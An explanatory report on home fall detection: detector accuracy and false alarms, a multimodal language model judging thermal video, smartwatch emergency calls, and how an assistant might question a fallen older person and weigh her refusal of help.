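Three figures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real falls it detects. The number of false alarms per day shows how often it disturbs people needlessly. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms triggered by real falls. Someone deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to know this last figure.

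Developers often instead report specificity, the share of non-falls that the detector correctly ignores. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) advises against this because there is no clear way to count the non-falls in a day. In an example from Bagalà and colleagues, a detector that checks every minute of two days and is wrong in 100 of those 2,880 minutes has a specificity above 96%, but it raises about two false alarms an hour. Li and colleagues' 27-day trial has a similar problem because it reports its false alarm rate, 0.00126%, as a share of non-fall activity. That would come to about one false alarm a day if the system made one judgment a second.

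Lowering the threshold detects more falls but also mistakes more ordinary movements for falls. Palmerini and colleagues measured this trade-off using 143 real falls by 40 people at moderate to high risk of falling, and 180 hours of ordinary daytime activity. The last column converts their hourly rates to a 12-hour day.

| Falls detected | False alarms per hour | False alarms per 12-hour day |
|---|---|---|
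| 54% | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 64% | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 81% | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 94% | 2.78 | 33 |
| 95% | 5.56 | 67 |

The last step doubles the false alarms in order to catch two more falls out of 143.

More recent methods have much the same trade-off between detecting falls and avoiding false alarms. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested five of them on continuous recordings from the same collection of real falls. The best detected 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, or 94% with 3.41 an hour. The recordings were 20-minute stretches around a fall, so they may not represent an ordinary day.

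The same paper proposes choosing the threshold that minimises the number of false alarms plus c times the number of missed falls, where c is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed fall. The paper uses c = 2 as an illustration, which gives a usable detector when every 20-minute recording contains a fall. That value would make little sense at home. For someone who falls twice a year, having no detector would give a total of four, so even a detector that caught every fall would be worth having only if it raised fewer than four false alarms a year. Anyone who would accept a false alarm every week in this case must think a missed fall is at least 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

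### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a woman falls twice a year and her detector has a sensitivity of 80%. It will raise 1.6 true alarms a year on average. The positive predictive value is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so it depends on how many false ones come with them:

| False alarms | True alarms per year | False alarms per year | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
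| One a day | 1.6 | 365 | 0.4% |
| One a month | 1.6 | 12 | 12% |
| One a year | 1.6 | 1 | 62% |

With one false alarm a day, a detector that caught every fall would raise the share of true alarms only from 0.4% to 0.5%. How often the woman falls matters more. If she fell once a month, 2.6% of alarms would be true with one false alarm a day, and 44% with one false alarm a month.

On these figures, with one false alarm a day, an assistant that called an ambulance after every alarm, whatever she said, would make about 228 needless calls for each fall it detected. With one false alarm a month, it would make seven or eight. The assistant therefore has good reason to check with her after an alarm, but an alarm from such a detector gives it little reason to override her if she says no.

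A second piece of evidence can help a great deal. Suppose the assistant checks whether she is still on the floor a minute later, and finds that she is after half of the detected falls but only one in 100 false alarms. Over a year, 0.8 true alarms and about 3.7 false ones would pass both checks, so 18% of alarms would be true instead of 0.4%. The numbers are invented, but they show why adding a second check can help more than slightly improving the first. The second check has to be able to fail independently of the first, though. A hot object that triggers a thermal sensor once may well trigger it again a minute later, whereas a different kind of sensor, or the woman's own answer, might reveal the mistake.

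### Staged falls and real ones

Real falls are hard to record. Bagalà and colleagues estimated that capturing 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of measurement, so most developers have asked healthy volunteers to fall on purpose. These volunteers know the fall is coming and usually land on something soft. *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) reports that many radar detectors are also trained and tested on scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins, and that such falls under-represent slow collapses and faints.

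In 2012 Bagalà's team tested 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls, nearly all by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. Each person wore a sensor on the lower back. On average the 13 algorithms detected only 57% of the real falls, though many had done almost perfectly on simulated ones. Over a full day's recording from each of three patients, they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms. The algorithm with the four conditions described above offered the best compromise between detecting falls and avoiding false alarms. Its developers had reported that it detected every simulated fall, with 0.6 false alarms a day. On the real recordings it detected 83% of falls and raised about five false alarms a day.

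The study is old, its patients were unusual, and its algorithms were simple, but commercial devices did no better in the following years. Palmerini and colleagues cite a wearable detector whose manufacturer reported a sensitivity of about 94% on simulated falls. When 18 people wore it, it detected 25% of their real falls. A pendant worn by 62 nursing home residents detected 19% of theirs.

Some later research systems did better, though they were tested on little data. The system in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* detected the only fall in 214 hours of recordings from a care home and raised 10 false alarms, or about one a day. The review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a home system that combined wearable sensors with wireless beacons. It detected 92% of falls and raised 0.65 false alarms a day, or four to five a week. If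 a user fell twice a year, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be for real falls. People with multiple sclerosis may fall more often than that, in which case the share would be higher.

### A language model that watches thermal video

A multimodal language model, which takes in video and sound as well as text, can judge whether a clip shows a fall without any training on falls. Junca and Junca (2026) tested this in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and a prototype home monitor with a thermal camera and a microphone. When a simple program detects a sudden sound or movement, it cuts a clip that starts three seconds before the event and usually ends 15 seconds after it. The model then decides whether an upright person collapsed onto the floor. If it answers yes, a speaker in the room asks, "Are you okay?"

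The laboratory test used a public collection of 32-by-24-pixel thermal recordings in which six adults aged 27 to 37 staged 15 types of fall. Junca and Junca did not use any recordings of two of the six people when developing the prompt. The model detected 69% of these two people's falls, excluding falls from bed. Across all six people, it detected 67%, and it classified none of the 499 non-falls as falls, including clips of people lying on the floor and getting up. It missed all 24 falls from bed because, at that resolution, a person on the bed looks much like a person on the floor beside it.

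For the home test, the prototype recorded a bedroom with a desk almost continuously for eight days. In 76 hours of ordinary life, the model reviewed 395 clips and raised no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2 a day. On the one day when the camera could see most of the floor, team members staged nine falls in view, and the model caught four. It caught none of 15 later falls that ended out of sight behind the bed or below the camera's view.

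The home test was hard for two conventional detectors, a handwritten rule that flags sudden descents and a classifier trained on the laboratory recordings. On the two held-out people, the rule caught 94% of falls and the classifier 100%, and each misjudged only 1.1% of non-falls. In the bedroom, the rule caught seven of the nine visible falls and raised 23.9 false alarms a day, while the classifier caught six and raised 14.2. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the team had revised its prompt after replaying recordings from the prototype but had never adjusted the other two detectors to that room.

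#### One sentence in the prompt

Many of the model's misses came from one instruction in its prompt, which said that a person who goes out of view, for instance behind furniture or below the edge of the picture, has not fallen. The team had added it for a camera that stood low behind a bed, because with an earlier prompt the model inferred falls the camera couldn't see and counted people who lay down deliberately as having fallen. The model then applied the instruction to people lying along the edge of the picture. In several cases its written explanation described someone losing balance and dropping, but concluded that this did not count as a fall.

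Without that sentence, the model caught 83% of the held-out laboratory falls instead of 69%, all nine visible falls in the bedroom instead of four, and 13 of the 15 hidden ones. It raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 clips of ordinary life, but it classified both deliberate lie-downs as falls. The sentence had therefore prevented two false alarms in staged scenes but had also caused the model to miss many falls. Junca and Junca recommend using the model only to report observations, such as where the person ended up, and leaving the decision rule to ordinary code that can account for the camera's position.

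Given the same request, the older Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86% of the held-out falls and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash caught 80%, so a routine update could have made the monitor less sensitive without anyone noticing. Sending an identical request twice changed the verdict on 4% of the laboratory clips. The median answer for a home clip took 21 seconds, and one in ten took more than 74 seconds.

For someone who refuses help, the most serious gap in detection comes after the fall. The model raised no alarm for any of 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor, including some from a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. It had been asked about a collapse, which these clips didn't show. Junca and Junca suggest asking separately whether anyone is on the floor now, and for how long. Trinh and colleagues designed their radar to answer that question.

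The study can't show how well the system would work on real falls by older people, because every fall was staged by a younger adult. The laboratory performers also got up within seconds, which made some of their falls look deliberate. The home results come from one room, with only nine visible falls. The team did not test how often the first program misses a fall and so never sends a clip to the model. They also excluded an afternoon of testing when the model reported a fall after someone dropped behind the bed and came back on all fours. Counting that afternoon as ordinary life would give one false alarm in 80 hours. Both authors founded the company that is developing the monitor, and they disclose both this and the excluded afternoon.

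### What a consumer watch does after a hard fall

Apple's watch waits for about a minute of stillness and then counts down 30 seconds, so if the wearer lies motionless and does not respond, it calls the emergency services about a minute and a half after the fall. The alert gets louder during the countdown so that somebody nearby might hear it.

When someone answers, the watch plays a recorded message that it has detected a hard fall and gives its location. It then lowers the volume so the wearer can speak. Apple tells people who don't need help to stay on the line and explain. This gives the woman a second chance to refuse, this time to a person trained to take emergency calls. The watch also records the fall in her health data unless she replies that she didn't fall.

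Apple turns on fall detection automatically for users who give their age as 55 or over. It warns that the watch cannot detect all falls and that active people are more likely to set it off, but gives no figure for either. Older wearers may have fewer false alarms. *Online Fall Detection Using Wrist Devices* found that a research detector worked better with older volunteers, whose movements were less vigorous.

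Other makers give the wearer less time or send the call elsewhere. Stride's alarm watch announces a detected fall for 20 seconds, then calls a monitoring team unless the wearer cancels with a short press of the button. An experimental watch described in *Personalized Fall Detection by Balancing Data with Selective Feedback Using Contrastive Learning* (2026) first asks whether the wearer fell and, if so, whether they need help. It keeps the answers to the first question for retraining. Asking the questions separately lets the wearer report a fall and still decline help, which a single "I'm OK" button does not.

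Google tested its watch on falls by stunt doubles and then on several hundred people for over a year, to make sure it would not flood emergency services with false alarms. The testers jumped, swam and did burpees. That is a sensible test for a watch many young people wear, but it provides less evidence about whether the watch would mistake an 82-year-old dropping heavily into an armchair for a fall.

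### What false alarms cost

A false alarm that leads only to a spoken question takes a few seconds, while one that leads to an emergency call can take up a dispatcher and a crew. A detector can therefore use a lower threshold for asking than for calling. Palmerini and colleagues similarly suggest that the right sensitivity depends on the detector's purpose. A research team that checks every alarm by telephone can use a very sensitive detector, but people who live with a home alarm won't accept so many interruptions.

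Even questions become a burden if they come too often. Junca and Junca write that households will switch off a monitor that interrupts them twice a day, and Palmerini and colleagues expect users to give up on a detector with too many false alarms, although neither team measured this. Switching off is easy, and on its help page Stride tells customers who find their watch too sensitive that they can turn fall detection off. In the trade magazine SDM, an alarm-industry body suggests disabling automatic emergency calls when a false alarm is likely and the user can't respond to it. Someone who does this to exercise in the morning and forgets to turn the feature back on has no automatic protection that night.

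False alerts may also affect how people feel about their health. In the study *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, 15 people received a watch alert for an irregular heart rhythm, and in 10 of them a medical monitor worn at the same time found no such rhythm. These 10 people reported lower physical well-being and less confidence in managing their symptoms than people who got no alerts. The group is too small, and heart alerts are too different from fall alarms, for us to know from this study how an older person would react to repeated questions about falling.

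The people who receive the alarms may stop trusting them too. Trinh and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms in care facilities can overwhelm staff and contribute to alarm fatigue, in which carers respond less to alarms because so many are false. Bagalà and colleagues wrote that fall detectors failed mainly because monitoring services rejected them for raising too many false alarms. In both settings, a detector that catches more falls in a test could lead to fewer people getting help if it also raises more false alarms.

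Emergency call centres have reported the burden of false alarms most publicly, but their figures rarely separate falls from other alerts. In one weekend in December 2022, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic alerts from crash detection, a related feature, on skiers' phones and watches, and none involved an emergency (MacRumors, 2022). Apple acknowledged soon afterwards that its devices had sometimes called emergency services when there had been no severe crash or hard fall, and said it had changed the software to reduce such calls (MacRumors, 2023). Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) describes automatic calls as an added strain on short-staffed centres and cites more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, in 2023.

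Fall detection is only one source of accidental 911 calls. Limestone County, Alabama, averaged 23 accidental calls a day in one month, according to Government Technology's *Children, Smartwatches Cause Most Accidental 911 Calls in Alabama*. Officials in the area said that the most common cause was children playing with a parent's phone, and that Apple Watch fall detection was another. Accidental calls are a real load on dispatchers, but these counts don't measure how much of that load comes from older people's fall detectors.

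Dispatchers can't ignore an automatic call. Elkhorn Media Group's *Walla Walla smartwatch users* (2025) explains that dispatchers in Walla Walla, Washington, ring back after a silent call, from a number the wearer won't recognise. SDM reports that the police must send an officer if nobody confirms that all is well. A woman who had taken off her hearing aids and gone to bed could therefore miss both the alert and the call, and wake to find the police at her door.

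## Asking the person and interpreting the answer

After a fall detector raises an alarm, the easiest next step is to ask the person. One question is usually enough to identify a false alarm. If the person did fall, the assistant has to judge from the answer both whether they are hurt and whether they are able to refuse help. Designers of home robots have worked mostly on judging whether the person is hurt, and their robots use a yes or no answer to decide whether to call for help.

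### What "okay" switches off

The robot dog that Meng and colleagues built combines the signs of an emergency into a score:

R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

Each letter is 1 if the robot has that piece of evidence and 0 if it doesn't. F stands for a fall in the last 30 seconds, L for lying down for at least five seconds, E for closed eyes for at least five seconds, and V for a phrase such as "I feel dizzy" in the last ten seconds. A score of 0.50 gives the person 60 seconds to answer "Are you okay?", 0.70 gives 40 seconds, and 0.90 gives 20. Lying down or closed eyes alone also starts a 60-second check, although either scores less than 0.50. New evidence can make the deadline earlier but never later.

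If the woman in the kitchen drops to the floor, the robot scores the fall at 0.55 and she has a minute to answer. A few seconds later the robot detects that she is lying down, the score rises to 0.90, and she then has 20 seconds to answer. When a researcher acted this out five times, the alarm came about 27 seconds after the first sign of the fall. When the researcher closed their eyes instead of lying down, it came after about 46 seconds. In the automated trials, which fed invented evidence directly into the software, the software followed its rules every time.

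Meng's team chose the weights by hand and warns that the score is not a calibrated probability of an emergency. The team demonstrated the "okay" and "help" commands on video but left them out of the logged trials, so "okay", which cancels the whole check, is one of the least tested parts of the system.

Suppose the woman has a concussion, which can leave a person dazed and forgetful. She says "I feel dizzy", the robot asks if she is okay, and she says "okay" out of habit. The software then deletes the fall and the dizziness from its evidence and stops counting the fact that she is lying on the floor. It would start another check if she fell again, used another distress phrase, or closed her eyes in view of the camera. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the camera often can't see the face of someone on the floor.

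The same robot has a much stricter rule for cancelling an alarm that has already started. It requires two "reset" commands within ten seconds, so that one accidental word can't end the response. A single "okay" from someone who may have hit her head deserves similar caution. It shows that she is conscious and can speak, which is a good reason to stop a 20-second countdown. The robot could stop the countdown but keep a record of the fall, then ask her a question that she can't answer with "okay".

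### Accepting a spoken refusal

*Enhancing Home Safety through Multisensory Robotic Detection of Fallen Persons* (Feilacher, Jakl and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that looks for people lying on the floor during its rounds. When it finds one, it stops and asks, "Do you need help?" The software sorts 398 possible phrases into 21 meanings, so "no" and "I'm OK" both count as a refusal. If the person refuses at any point, the robot goes back to cleaning or returns to its base.

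If the person gives an unclear answer or stays silent, the robot repeats the question and asks for a yes or no. After two such failures it asks again in a sterner tone, and after two more it alerts an emergency service, which also receives a picture of the person. If the person asks for help, the robot calls the service straight away.

The vacuum cleaner should recognise "I'm fine, don't call anyone" as a refusal and leave, whereas the robot dog would sound the alarm, and neither response depends on whether the person is able to decide.

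Six people aged 60 to 80 each had the vacuum cleaner at home for about a month. In 184 days in total, it raised one false alarm, when it mistook a pile of clothes for a person while the participant was out. Asking can prevent a false alarm only if somebody is there to answer. The participants also lay down to simulate emergencies, but an uninjured volunteer who knows the routine gives clearer answers than someone who has just hit her head.

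The care-home robot described in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) alerts staff as soon as it detects a fall and questions the resident afterwards. This makes sense where a nurse is down the corridor and a false alarm means only a short walk. In a private home, the same order would mean calling for help before the person had a chance to refuse it.

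Li Auto's *StreamingClaw Technical Report* (2026) describes a household robot skill that asks the person first and dials an emergency contact if the software judges the situation critical. The hard part is deciding what counts as critical, because a woman who can't stand but clearly says no might or might not qualify.

Liu's team also showed why it helps to have a language model interpret the answer. When someone said "I feel dizzy", the team's model alerted a nurse in nine of ten trials, while a keyword system never did. Such a model could also detect both the reassurance and the symptom in "I'm fine, just a bit dizzy".

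### A check-in for the kitchen

The assistant can probe each of the four abilities with one ordinary question, but first it should say what it thinks happened and whether it has called anyone. It might begin, "I think you've just fallen in the kitchen. I haven't called anyone. What happened?" Telling the person that no one has been called matters because a person who fears that an ambulance is already coming may say whatever they think will stop it.

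Next, the assistant should ask whether she hit her head, whether anything hurts, and whether she can get up. If she says she can't breathe or is bleeding heavily, or if she says yes to help at any point, it should skip the remaining questions and offer to call at once.

The assistant must also tell her about the danger. It could say, "If you hit your head, it can bleed inside while you still feel well. That's uncommon but serious." It doesn't need to present her blood thinner as a special danger, since Dubucs and colleagues found no link between these drugs and bleeding in people scanned after a fall.

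The four questions then follow. The table shows how two women might answer them, along with the opening question.

| The assistant's question | Answers that support the refusal | Answers that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| "What happened?" | "My slipper caught on the mat and I sat down hard." | "Nothing's happened. I'm in bed." |
| Understanding: "Can you tell me what I'm worried about?" | "That I've banged my head and it's bleeding inside." | "You're worried about the oven." |
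| Appreciation: "Could that be happening to you?" | "It could if I'd hit it, but I landed on my hip." | "No, because I haven't fallen." |
| Reasoning: "Why would you rather nobody came?" | "Last time I waited six hours in hospital with a bruise. My neighbour comes at eight." | "My husband will be home soon. He'll see to it." (He died nine years ago.) |
| Expressing a choice: "So what would you like me to do?" | "No ambulance. You can ask me again later." | "Yes, get someone. No, don't. Who are you calling?" |

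The first woman may be underestimating the danger, but she knows what happened, can apply the warning to herself, and has a reason that fits her life. Her refusal is also narrower than "don't call anyone", because she doesn't mind further questions and seems happy for her neighbour to find out in the morning.

The second woman is just as fluent and polite. Any one of her answers could have an innocent explanation. She might have misheard the question about the worry. But together, her answers suggest that she doesn't know where she is or what has happened. The assistant can recognise the answer about her husband as a warning sign only if it knows he is dead.

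Some answers should count for very little as evidence of whether a person has capacity. "Because I said so" is a poor reason, but people with full capacity often give poor reasons. A woman who tells the assistant to mind its own business hasn't answered its questions, so the assistant shouldn't treat her as having failed them and has to rely on what it can observe. If she gets up, puts away the glass, turns off the light and walks to bed at her usual pace, the assistant learns more from that than it would from asking another question.

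The wording of the questions matters too. Someone who hasn't heard the question can easily answer yes to "You're all right, aren't you?" but can't give a convincing answer to "What happened?" by accident. The wording in the table is only an illustration, and anyone who wanted to use it would have to test it on people who are frightened, in pain or confused.

The assistant also needs two time limits. Twenty seconds may be long enough to wait if the person is silent and still, but not if they are talking. The woman with cognitive impairment in Vlaeyen and colleagues' recordings needed far longer than that just to use her alarm. A system that treats a slow answer as no answer will call for help most often for the people who need the most time to explain why they don't want it.

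### When to ask again

A single answer, even a good one, is weak evidence of a person's condition. People say "I'm fine" out of habit, and they may say it before they have tried to move. Someone who is embarrassed or half asleep may give a worse account of themselves at first than they would five minutes later. Their condition can also change, especially if they are bleeding slowly inside the skull.

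Repeating a question within a minute adds little, because whatever distorted the first answer will probably distort the second. A later question is more informative, particularly if it is a different one. For example, the assistant could wait ten minutes and then ask the person what the two of them talked about earlier. Forgetting the conversation wouldn't invalidate the person's refusal, but it would be worrying if their memory is usually good.

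The assistant should also ask again whenever something changes, such as when the person starts vomiting or speaking less clearly, and when she is still on the floor after saying she was about to get up. If she said she hadn't hit her head and then complains of a headache, she based her earlier refusal on something that may have been wrong.

Once she has gone back to bed, repeated questions become a problem because silence could mean that she is asleep or that she is unconscious. The assistant could avoid some of this confusion by telling her the plan while she is awake: "I'll ask how you are at half past two and at four. If you don't answer, I'll ring your neighbour. Is that all right?" If she agrees, she has decided in advance that the assistant should treat her silence as a reason to ring. If she doesn't, the assistant at least knows that she objects before it has to decide.

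The assistant can't fairly keep repeating the question until the person says yes, because that wears the person down. It needs a reason each time it asks again, such as a change in the person's condition or a time the two have agreed on.

### What can mislead the listener

#### Mishearing on both sides

Hearing loss can make a capable person look confused. A woman without her hearing aids may catch the tone of a question and guess at the words. If she replies with something about the oven, that may be a reasonable answer to what she thought she heard. Before taking an odd answer as a sign of confusion, the assistant should ask again more slowly, and show the question on a screen if she can see one.

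The assistant can also mishear her. *DESAMO* (Choi, Jung and Kim, 2025) tested home systems on 300 recorded commands from speakers aged 65 or over. One system transcribed "Decrease the heating" as "to increase the heating", so it chose the opposite action. Dropping "don't" from "don't call anyone" would also reverse the meaning, and the remaining words are close to "call someone", one of the phrases that the robot vacuum treats as a request for help.

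Choi's team proposed a model that works directly from the sound, without a transcript. It understood 98% of the commands, compared with 96% and 97% for two systems that used transcripts. That is about two more commands in 300 than the better of these. The recordings were fairly clean, and the speakers were giving orders to a smart home and were probably uninjured. The simplest protection against mishearing is to repeat the refusal back: "You don't want me to call anyone. Have I got that right?"

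Accent and native language affect how machines and people interpret speech. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, cite earlier research in which speech recognition made more errors with non-native speakers, but they had no data on accent or dialect in their own calls. *A Multilingual Framework for Dysarthria* (2025) cites a study in which listeners' native language changed how they rated slurred speech. An assistant could therefore mistake a person's lifelong way of speaking for a sign of stroke.

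#### Trouble finding words

About a third of stroke patients have aphasia, a language disorder. A person with aphasia may understand the question but be unable to find the words to answer it, or may say "no" when she means "yes". The assistant should therefore offer a button or a picture as well as a spoken question.

Software can detect aphasia when it has enough speech to analyze. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech*, Barberis, De Clercq and colleagues (2024) had 62 people with aphasia and 57 without it describe a picture. Their software classified 86.6% of them correctly, mainly from how fluently they spoke. "I'm fine" contains almost no speech for such software to analyze, which is another reason to ask what happened.

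#### Old symptoms and new ones

Some people's usual speech would alarm a stranger. Dysarthria, or slurred and poorly controlled speech, occurs in up to 90% of people with Parkinson's disease and up to 60% of stroke patients, according to the studies cited in *A Multilingual Framework for Dysarthria*. Someone with dementia may ask the same question every evening. The assistant needs to know whether the person is different from yesterday. A device that has been in her home for years can judge this better than an ambulance crew, provided she has agreed to let it keep a record of how she usually talks.

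Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking, often caused by infection, drugs or injury. It is easily confused with dementia, and a person can have both. *Boosting Delirium Identification Accuracy With Sentiment-Based Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that delirium affects up to half of older medical inpatients and is hard to identify. The paper's software looks for delirium in hospital records after the episode, so it doesn't help a voice-only assistant.

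Low blood sugar can also cause confusion, and it may have caused the fall. *Effectiveness and User Perception of an In-Vehicle Voice Warning for Hypoglycemia* points out that low blood sugar reduces drivers' attention. For the same reason, she may not be able to follow a long question. If she wears a glucose sensor, the assistant should check its reading before drawing any conclusion from her answers.

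#### Somebody else in the room

When an assistant asks a woman if she is okay, the reply it hears may come from the television, or from a husband who calls out "She's fine, turn it off." His answer is useful because it shows that she isn't alone, but just being there doesn't entitle him to refuse help for her. The assistant should speak to her by name and wait for her own reply.

Other people can also pressure her into an answer. A daughter may insist on the hospital, or a carer who caused the injury may want to hide it. Asking aloud whether somebody is pressuring her could make things worse. It would be safer to use a question she can answer with yes or no without revealing to the other person what she was asked, or a button or code word agreed beforehand. If the assistant suspects pressure, it should ask again once she is alone.

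### Can software hear that something is wrong?

An assistant can't yet reliably tell from a person's voice whether they are drunk, confused or having a stroke. The error rates are too high to justify asking fewer questions, and the best results come from conditions unlike those in a home at night.

#### Alcohol

Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, recorded 18 people reading short phrases while sober and again after drinking enough to reach the American legal limit for driving, a breath alcohol level of 0.08%. Their best model classified 61% of the clips correctly. Its AUC was about 0.65, which means that, given one drunk clip and one sober clip, it would identify the drunk one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

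Some people sounded clearly different after drinking, while others hardly changed. Giving the software a sober sample of the same person's voice made little difference, so teaching a home assistant how its user normally sounds may not help much. The researchers conclude that sound should only support other evidence. They also caution that breath alcohol is not the same as impairment, which is what matters for a refusal.

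*Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024) reports a somewhat higher figure, 73%, for the winning team in a 2011 challenge to tell sober from intoxicated speakers by a single utterance. The challenge used different recordings and a different alcohol threshold, so the two results don't show whether the technology has improved, and neither would justify overriding a person's refusal.

#### Slurred speech

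Software detects slurring better than it detects drinking, especially when the slurring is severe. The method in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) identified 85% of speakers with severe dysarthria and correctly ruled out 82% of the rest. The study had 867 speakers, 58 of them with severe dysarthria, so the method found about 49 severe cases and wrongly flagged about 146 other speakers. It was less accurate at separating moderate or severe slurring from mild slurring and normal speech, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76.

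Software that assesses speech can be much less accurate with new speakers or new recordings. In *A Multi-modal Approach to Dysarthria Detection and Severity Assessment* (Anuprabha, Gurugubelli and colleagues, 2024), the software graded the severity of dysarthria with 98% accuracy for speakers it had been trained on, but only 52% for new ones. In *SpeechDx* (2026), a set of tests for clinical speech software, some detectors trained on one collection of recordings did no better than chance on another.

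Models are getting better at detecting dysarthria. Amiri, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Large Audio Language Models with Low-Level Acoustic Features*, trained two language models that take in sound directly, and both beat earlier detectors. But even a perfect detector of slurring wouldn't reveal its cause, which might be a stroke, Parkinson's disease or missing dentures.

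#### Stroke

The strongest evidence about stroke comes from real telephone calls. Wenstrup's team trained software on calls to Copenhagen's emergency and medical helplines and tested it on 344,030 helpline calls from 2021, of which 757 concerned a stroke. The call-takers identified 52.7% of the strokes, and 17.1% of their suspicions were correct. The software identified 63.0%, and 24.9% of its alarms were correct. It found about 80 more strokes than the call-takers did but still missed about 280.

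This software analyses a transcript, not the voice. The word that pointed most strongly to a stroke was "ambulance", perhaps because the software had partly learned to recognise when the call-taker already suspected one. Other strong indicators included "left", "right", "double vision" and "blood clot". "I'm fine, don't call anyone" contains no such clues. People ring a helpline to describe a problem, whereas the woman in the kitchen is trying to end the conversation. The assistant would have to ask her about weakness on one side or trouble with her sight before such software had anything to analyse.

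A second model, described in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, combined transcripts with clinical data. It detected 81.0% of strokes and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the other calls. It also detected nine of the 14 strokes that emergency operators had missed. Both studies suggest that software can help a trained call-taker notice a stroke, but they are weaker evidence about software that has to conduct the conversation alone.

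Hoang, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Digital FAST*, report a much higher accuracy, 95.8%, for software that examines a person's face, speech and arm movements. The 37 participants acted out stroke symptoms, such as smiling with one side of the face, while sitting in front of a phone on a tripod in a quiet room. The software therefore learned to tell acted symptoms from normal behaviour, and real symptoms may be slighter or look different. Hoang's team also cites systems trained on real emergency-room patients, which are more convincing, but those patients had already reached hospital.

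#### Confusion and low blood sugar

The studies collected in *Ten Years of Research on Automatic Voice and Speech Analysis* used speech from tasks such as reading aloud to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, with 80% to 98% accuracy. But Alzheimer's is a lasting illness, and these studies didn't test for sudden confusion, which matters more after a fall.

The evidence for detecting low blood sugar from the voice is even more limited. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* reviews research in which several measures of the voice changed in women with type 1 diabetes when their blood sugar was low. An average change across a group doesn't show how often software would correctly judge whether a particular woman's blood sugar was low at a given time.

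For now, if a person's voice sounds unusual, the assistant has good reason to ask another question but little reason to override a refusal. A normal voice is also weak evidence that someone is unimpaired, since some of Greer's drunk participants sounded much as they did when sober.

### Language models as judges of capacity

An assistant with a language model could judge what the person says rather than how their voice sounds. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) tested a related use of language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*. They used the records of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to a hospital for a legal capacity assessment. A board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, one of three other legal measures, or no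 guardianship. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet a written summary of each case and the relevant law, and asked them to choose among the same options.

Gemini agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, ChatGPT in 82.5% and Claude in 79.5%. The board had recommended full guardianship for 65.8% of these people, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with the board that often. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The differences between the three models were small enough to be due to chance.

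The models did worst on Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code, which lets adults who can't manage their affairs because of old age, disability, inexperience or serious illness ask for guardianship themselves. The board had chosen this article in 27 cases. ChatGPT and Gemini each identified eight of them and Claude identified six. The models mostly recommended full guardianship on grounds of mental disorder instead. They were therefore most likely to make mistakes about people who had kept some ability to decide, and they usually erred towards taking more control away.

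The summaries were partly at fault. Article 408 depends on the person's own request, but the summaries didn't mention whether the person had made one, because the court records didn't reliably include that information. Aydogan's team thinks this gap and the models' weakness at weighing partial ability both contributed to the errors. A home assistant could make the same mistake if its designers gave it a person's diagnoses and sensor readings but no record of what the person had said they wanted.

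The agreement figures are little evidence of how well a model would handle a conversation with a woman on her kitchen floor. Guardianship is a lasting legal arrangement that covers many decisions, whereas she is making one decision tonight. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better on the same summaries. More importantly, forensic specialists had already done most of the assessment before the models read the summaries. They had gone through each file, picked out what mattered and put it into clear clinical language. The study's sample case, for example, already describes impaired orientation, impaired insight and difficulty following the interview.

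In the kitchen, nobody has made those observations. The assistant has to choose the questions, hear the answers over a running tap, and work out whether a long pause means confusion, pain or annoyance. It may have only a minute or two, and its questions can alarm her or lead her towards an answer. The models in the study couldn't ask questions, so the results don't show how well they would have asked them.

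The researchers also didn't test whether slightly different wording would have changed the verdicts. When they repeated the exercise a month later with exactly the same text, the models gave the same answer in 94% to 97% of cases. But a woman who explains twice why she doesn't want an ambulance will use different words each time, and the assistant's verdict shouldn't depend on which version it hears.

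## How much a refusal should count: the ethical positions

Even an assistant that judged capacity perfectly would need a rule for how much a refusal should count. Designers must decide whether an assistant may ever call for help against the wishes of someone who understands the danger, and what it should do when it can't tell whether the person understands. Philosophers have argued about the first question since the nineteenth century, mostly with governments and doctors in mind.

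### Soft and hard paternalism

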